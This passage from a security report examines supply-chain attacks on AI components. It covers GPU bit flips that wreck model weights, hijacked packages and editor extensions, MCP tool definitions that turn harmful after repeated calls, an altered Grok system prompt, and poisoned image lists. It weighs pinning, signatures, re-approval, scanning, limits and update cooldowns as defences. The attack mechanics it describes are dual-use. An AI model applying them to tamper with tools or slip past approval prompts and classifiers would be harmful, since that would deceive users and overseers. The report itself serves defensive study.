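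Flipping a single bit was enough to ruin a model. Each weight was a 16-bit number, with some bits holding the digits and others the exponent, which sets the scale. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. One image-recognition model fell from 80.26% accuracy to 0.02%, and the other four tested fell to 0.12% or less. These were the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were enough on average to eliminate over 99% of a model's accuracy. Flipping the bits that hold the digits had almost no effect.

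The researchers found only eight such bits in the four sections of memory they tested, and none on two other NVIDIA processors, the A100 and the RTX 3080. They had turned off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flip. Turning it on stopped the attack, but reduced the available memory by about 6.5% and slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA urged customers to enable ECC.

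That advice held for about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA processors with ECC off, compared with 16 in the earlier study, by reading the rows next to the target more intensively. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same small block of memory. ECC can detect two but not repair them, and it may "correct" three into a wrong value without warning.

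With ECC on, the researchers crashed an A6000 about once an hour. They also gained full control of the machine. An attacker with that much control doesn't need to flip bits in a model, since they could replace the model or switch off the program that checks its signature.

OSG (2026), a network that shares computers among research institutions, relayed NVIDIA's revised guidance in August. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but together with hardware isolation, which limits what the graphics processor can reach in the rest of the machine. It also advises customers to review how they share processors and to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. NVIDIA says that properly configured isolation can block or substantially limit the takeover, although Lin and colleagues assumed in their attack that it was on.

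The insurer may not be able to follow all of this advice on rented hardware. Lin and colleagues' cloud provider gave them no way to turn on ECC for three of the four processors. The insurer can ask for a processor that it doesn't share with other customers, and it can regularly test its model with a few questions that have known answers. A model whose accuracy has dropped to almost nothing would fail this test at once, and reloading it from the verified file would restore the weights.

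## What the cases share, where they differ and which checks would have worked

In most of the cases so far, someone compromised an approved component by supplying different content under a name that users had already accepted. Flipping bits in a graphics processor is a more unusual method. The table compares fourteen cases. The first seven are real incidents, and the other seven are researchers' experiments or demonstrations.

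| Case | Reviewed | What changed | Who changed it | Route | Harm confirmed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Earlier releases | Malware in new releases | Thieves with a publishing token | New content, old name | Yes, a breach at Mercor | The malware crashed a machine |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Earlier releases | An added install script | Someone with a stolen token | New content, old name | Unwanted program installed, no known theft | A security firm's monitoring |
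| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Earlier releases | One line that copied emails | The publisher | New content, old name | No named victim | A security firm's monitoring |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor | Earlier versions | An added backdoor | A thief with a Cursor credential | New content, old name | Up to 5,000 users received it | A security firm found the file |
| Copied Paperclip skills | Skill files of early July | An added setup guide | The publisher | New content, old name | Number of victims unknown | A security firm, preparing a talk |
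| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | xAI's approved prompt | The live prompt | Someone xAI has not named | New content, old name | False claims in public posts | Users noticed |
| Deadbugz | Tool definitions | Definitions after three calls | The server's author, in advance | Hidden condition | None known | A security firm's investigation |
| Image lists | The original pictures | Pictures at expired domains | A domain's new owner | Link to unreviewed content | Demonstration | – |
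| Reclaimed model names | The original model | The whole model | A name's new owner | New content, old name | Demonstration | – |
| Alexa skill | The certified skill | Its back end | The developer | New content, old name | Demonstration | – |
| WhatsApp demonstration | A tool's description | The description | The server's operator | New content, old name | Demonstration | – |
| Cursor's stored approvals | A command in a project file | The command | Anyone able to edit the project | New content, old name | Demonstration | – |
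| AIR's skill | The skill's files | A linked page | AIR | Link to unreviewed content | Email addresses collected | AIR announced it |
| Bit flips in graphics memory | The model file | The copy in memory | Another user of the processor | Alteration after loading | Demonstration | – |

### Approvals attached to names

In ten of the fourteen cases, the approval applied to a name, a version range or a supplier, and nothing tied it to the reviewed content or to what that content did when it ran. An engineer who approved LiteLLM in January had in effect approved anything that its publisher, or someone who had stolen the publisher's token, released in March.

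Names can also change owners. GitHub retires popular names to prevent this, but that doesn't always work. SecurityWeek's *Thousands of Code Packages Vulnerable to Repojacking Attacks* describes how the security company Checkmarx got around the protection. GitHub's check failed if an attacker took over the old account name and created the repository at almost the same moment, so the protection itself had a race between check and use. The flaw affected about 4,000 packages until GitHub fixed it.

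Four cases don't fit the pattern. AIR's skill and the image lists stayed exactly as reviewers had accepted them, but the content at an outside address they pointed to changed. The Deadbugz server's code already contained the harmful text, but a reviewer who tried each tool only once would have stopped before it appeared. In the attack on graphics memory, approving the exact file would not have protected anyone once the program had loaded it. Grok fits only loosely, since xAI did review changes to the prompt but somebody bypassed the review.

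According to the published accounts, no check in a user's own software revealed any of the seven incidents. Security firms found five, and Grok's users noticed its false claims. The malware in LiteLLM was discovered only because a programming mistake by the attackers crashed a machine, so more careful attackers might have stayed hidden for longer.

### Five controls tested on each case

The next table assumes that the user approved the component while it was harmless and then applied one control strictly. Re-approval covers everything the user's software receives, including tool definitions. Scanning includes repeated tests of a model or service. Limits are rules on what a component may read, send or execute, and they are enforced outside the model. "Partly" means the control works only under some conditions.

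| Case | Pinning by hash | Signature check | Re-approval on change | Repeated scanning | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Cline | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Claude Code extension | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Copied Paperclip skills | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
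| Grok's prompt | No | No | No | No | No |
| Deadbugz | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Image lists | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Reclaimed model names | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Alexa skill | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| WhatsApp demonstration | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cursor's stored approvals | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| AIR's skill | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
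| Bit flips in graphics memory | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

These cases cover many kinds of component and aren't a random sample, so the totals don't show how common each attack is.

Pinning works in eight cases. It fails for Alexa and Grok because users have no copy to pin. The servers in the WhatsApp demonstration and Deadbugz contained both the harmless and the harmful text from the start, so pinning their code would have preserved the attack. Pinning also misses changes to AIR's page, which was outside the pinned files, and changes in graphics memory, which a file hash doesn't cover.

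A pin also has to cover whatever the component installs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a script named a Python package without fixing its version. When a reviewer read the script, the package was harmless or didn't exist yet. The attacker could publish a harmful version later, and the next run would install it without any change to the skill's own files. Reviewers should reject skills with unpinned dependencies, because an honest author can easily pin the package but a malicious one won't.

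Cline is the only case in which a signature check would clearly have helped, because version 2.3.0 lacked the attestation that StepSecurity says legitimate releases carry. Rizwan says that versions from 2.4.0 onwards "now include" attestations, however, so earlier releases may not have had them consistently. LiteLLM's users probably had no attestation to check, because PyPI says the project adopted Trusted Publishers, which makes attestations possible, only after the attack. A signature from Anthropic would have exposed the altered extension, and one from the original publisher would have exposed the stranger's model, if they had signed their files and the user's software had been set to require their signatures. In most of the other cases, the person who made the harmful change was entitled to sign it. A signature on an image list covers the images only if the list includes their hashes,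 and no file signature covers a copy in memory.

Re-approval works well against changed tool definitions and commands. For packages, its success depends on what the user is shown. A request to update LiteLLM from 1.82.6 to 1.82.7 gives the user no reason to refuse, but a comparison of postmark-mcp's code would have shown the extra line. Approval prompts have often shown too little. Invariant Labs found that Cursor's confirmation window hid a stolen login key from the user even in its extended view. Re-approval also fails when the user's software detects no change, as with AIR, Alexa, Grok and the bit flips, and nobody could individually approve replaced pictures in a list of millions.

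Repeated scanning works only if the scanner receives the same content as the victims, detects the danger and finishes in time. A scan of every file would probably have caught the setup guide in the copied Paperclip skills. A scanner that called the Deadbugz tools fewer than three times would have passed them. Koi says its monitoring system flagged postmark-mcp when version 1.0.16 changed the tool's behaviour, but the public learned of it eight days after the release. A scan of models and pictures can find dangerous code or an obvious mismatch with a caption, but it may miss a backdoor trained into a model or a well-chosen picture. Regular test questions would reveal a model ruined by a bit flip, though only after it had given some wrong answers. A weekly test would probably have missed Grok's change, which lasted less than a day.

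Limits on what a component could do would have stopped six of the attacks. If a machine had been allowed to contact only approved addresses, LiteLLM's malware could not have sent stolen keys from it to the attackers. A user who had disabled install scripts would have received Cline 2.3.0 without OpenClaw. SecurityWeek reports that `npm install` now runs dependencies' scripts only if the user allows them.

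In six other cases, limits would only have reduced the damage. Without administrator rights, the Claude Code extension could still look for passwords. A reclaimed model's code can still misuse whatever permissions the cloud platform gives it, and a confined email tool can still add a hidden recipient unless a rule checks for one. An Alexa skill without access to the user's address can still ask questions. A command confined to one project can still damage that project, and isolation doesn't stop an attacker from flipping bits on a shared processor. Limits do nothing about poisoned pictures or Grok's false claims, because the harm there comes from what the model learns or writes.

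Together, pinning and limits would have stopped eleven of the attacks. The exceptions are the Alexa, Grok and bit-flip attacks, which all involve machines that someone else runs or shares.

### Waiting a few days before updating

A user who can't review every release can at least let other people try it first. They can set a waiting period, or cooldown, so that their software ignores any release less than, say, three days old, and hope that someone finds any malware by then.

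*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of waiting before adopting a new release to 2019. That year Renovate, a program that proposes updates to developers, added a delay because npm let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break a project that had adopted it immediately. In 2025, security became the main reason for waiting. According to Willison's *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026), pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm's own installer, added delays in September 2025. Python's standard installer, pip, followed in version 26.1, according to InfoQ's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* (2026).

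The largest change came on 14 July 2026, when GitHub announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) that Dependabot, its update program, would by default propose a new version only after that version had been on its registry for at least three days. Security updates skip the wait, and developers can change its length or turn it off.

Dependabot's waiting period only delays its proposals to update. A build server that fetches the newest release by itself doesn't use Dependabot, so the insurer's daily build would still have installed LiteLLM 1.82.7. To prevent that, the engineers would have needed a waiting period in the installer.

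This table shows which attacks users would have avoided by setting a waiting period in their own software. The entries for skills and editor extensions apply only if the software offers such a setting.

| Attack | Time until removal or public report | 3-day wait | 7-day wait | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
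| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Claude Code extension | About 11 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | 8 days | Not avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| Copied Paperclip skills | 22 days | Not avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided |
| Deadbugz | No new release | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The harmful version of postmark-mcp came out on 17 September 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September. An installer that waited three days before accepting new versions would have accepted this one on 20 September and forwarded the user's mail for five days before anyone published a warning. A seven-day wait would have ended on 24 September, a day before the report. An installer that relied on a public malware database would have needed a slightly longer wait,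 because OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) appeared on 26 September.

Waiting before adopting a new release does not help with a server like Deadbugz, because its operator can change its definitions whenever a client asks for them, without issuing a release. Waiting would not have helped with Trivy's moved tags either, because the attackers pointed years-old version tags at new code.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases the three-day figure on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and says waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. In one of its examples, harmful versions of the JavaScript packages chalk and debug were available for roughly two hours in September 2025. The review could include only attacks that someone found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant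 backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

The same month, PyPI also stopped publishers from adding files to a release more than two weeks old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). This limit is easy to mistake for a waiting period. Previously, a thief with a publishing token could have added a poisoned file to a version that users had trusted for years. Pinning file hashes would have kept users from receiving that file, but pinning only the version number might not have.

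PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method. It had hesitated to set the limit because some projects add files to old releases to support new versions of Python. A check of the 15,000 most popular packages found that only 56 (0.4%) had done so for Python 3.14 after the 14-day limit. The rule doesn't delay new releases, so it wouldn't have affected LiteLLM 1.82.7. PyPI also warns users not to rely on the rule yet, because they have no official way to check whether a release is closed.

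A waiting period helps only if someone detects the attack before it ends. Willison, who called waiting periods "our best defense right now" in September 2026, says they depend on the attack being "spotted by someone else". If everybody waited, detection would weaken somewhat but not stop. With a universal three-day wait, nobody's machine would have crashed on the first morning of the LiteLLM attack and exposed it. But the firms that monitor registries examine new releases without waiting, and they found Cline 2.3.0 and postmark-mcp.

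Few projects chose to delay Dependabot's updates before GitHub made a delay the default. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects with a working Dependabot configuration, or about 9%, adopted a delay in the ten months to April 2026. Of the settings that specified a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. One project had misspelled the setting's name, so its four-day delay had no effect.

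### Old versions and unrepaired flaws

Staying on a reviewed version also means keeping its flaws. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measured this trade-off by simulating which package versions npm would have installed for a large sample of projects over 12 months. As the researchers expected, projects that pinned their direct dependencies, the packages they name themselves, kept more outdated and vulnerable code. Unexpectedly, pinning also increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub projects studied.

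The researchers attribute this to how npm chooses versions. It tries to install one copy of a package that several others can share. An exact pin can prevent sharing, so npm also installs another version, which may bring in unpinned dependencies of its own.

The paper's title is too broad for the insurer's situation. A lockfile also covers indirect dependencies, but a package can't pass its lockfile on to its users. According to the programmer Daniel Hnyk, whom Willison (2026) quotes in *LiteLLM Hack*, 88% of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM did not restrict its version in a way that would have excluded the malware. The limit on lockfiles may partly excuse those packages. If every library required exact versions, the requirements would often conflict.

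He et al. therefore favour coordinated action. In their simulations, pinning dependencies inside 100 carefully chosen packages cut the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass their whole set of pinned versions to their users, which it doesn't.

GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* recommends delaying routine updates but installing security fixes immediately. This removes most of the conflict between waiting and patching quickly, provided that someone has labelled the fix as a security update. If a publisher fixes a flaw without saying so, users with a seven-day wait stay exposed for another week.

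Developers also have to accept the updates that arrive. A 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin, cited by Tanaka and colleagues, found that projects with automated update proposals updated 1.6 times as often as others but merged only about a third of the proposals. There are no recent measurements of how long a pinned model or skill typically stays vulnerable after a fix is available.

### Prompts that users stop reading

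Re-approval works only if people read what they approve. In the best recent measurement, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to run individual commands. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, the experiment replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have caught 943.

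Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own code. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

A client that asks users to re-approve a tool only when its definition has changed, and highlights the new words, may get more considered answers than one that asks before every call, partly because it asks less often. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. They may have rejected plans for being unhelpful rather than dangerous, but they were evidently reading them. Too many prompts can also lead users to turn them off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips them.

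### Better review or tighter limits

Security specialists broadly agree that companies need both review and containment, but they disagree about which deserves more effort.

The case for review is that one careful check can protect many users. Checking who was really behind the package or the web address would probably have protected a company from both postmark-mcp and AIR's skill. The Hacker News (2026) recommends getting all new skills from a single source that the company controls, and checking them again whenever anything changes. Koi similarly argues for approving packages before they reach employees' machines, and sells a product that does this. Review is also the only option for training data, which performs no action that a rule could block.

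Advocates of containment reply that the harmful content may not exist yet at the time of review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that in SafeDep's demonstration no malicious file existed anywhere at that point, so even a perfect scanner would have found nothing. Fogel argues that an enforced policy should require permission for reading sensitive files, sending email and running code, regardless of the tool's description. Such a policy doesn't depend on predicting how a supplier will behave later.

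However, containment takes continuing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolating an agent's tools safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A classifier needs less configuration but makes mistakes. When tested on deliberately difficult attacks by the research company Apollo Research, Anthropic's classifier still missed 7% after improvements.

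Whether to put more effort into reviewing a component or restricting it therefore depends on the component. The insurer would gain more from restricting what it sends to the repair-price server than from studying the tool's description, which the operator can rewrite soon after the review. With a base model, it should put more work into choosing the publisher, testing the files and recording their hashes, because those files will stay the same for as long as it keeps them. An email tool needs both review and restrictions, because it is normally used to send private text to other people.
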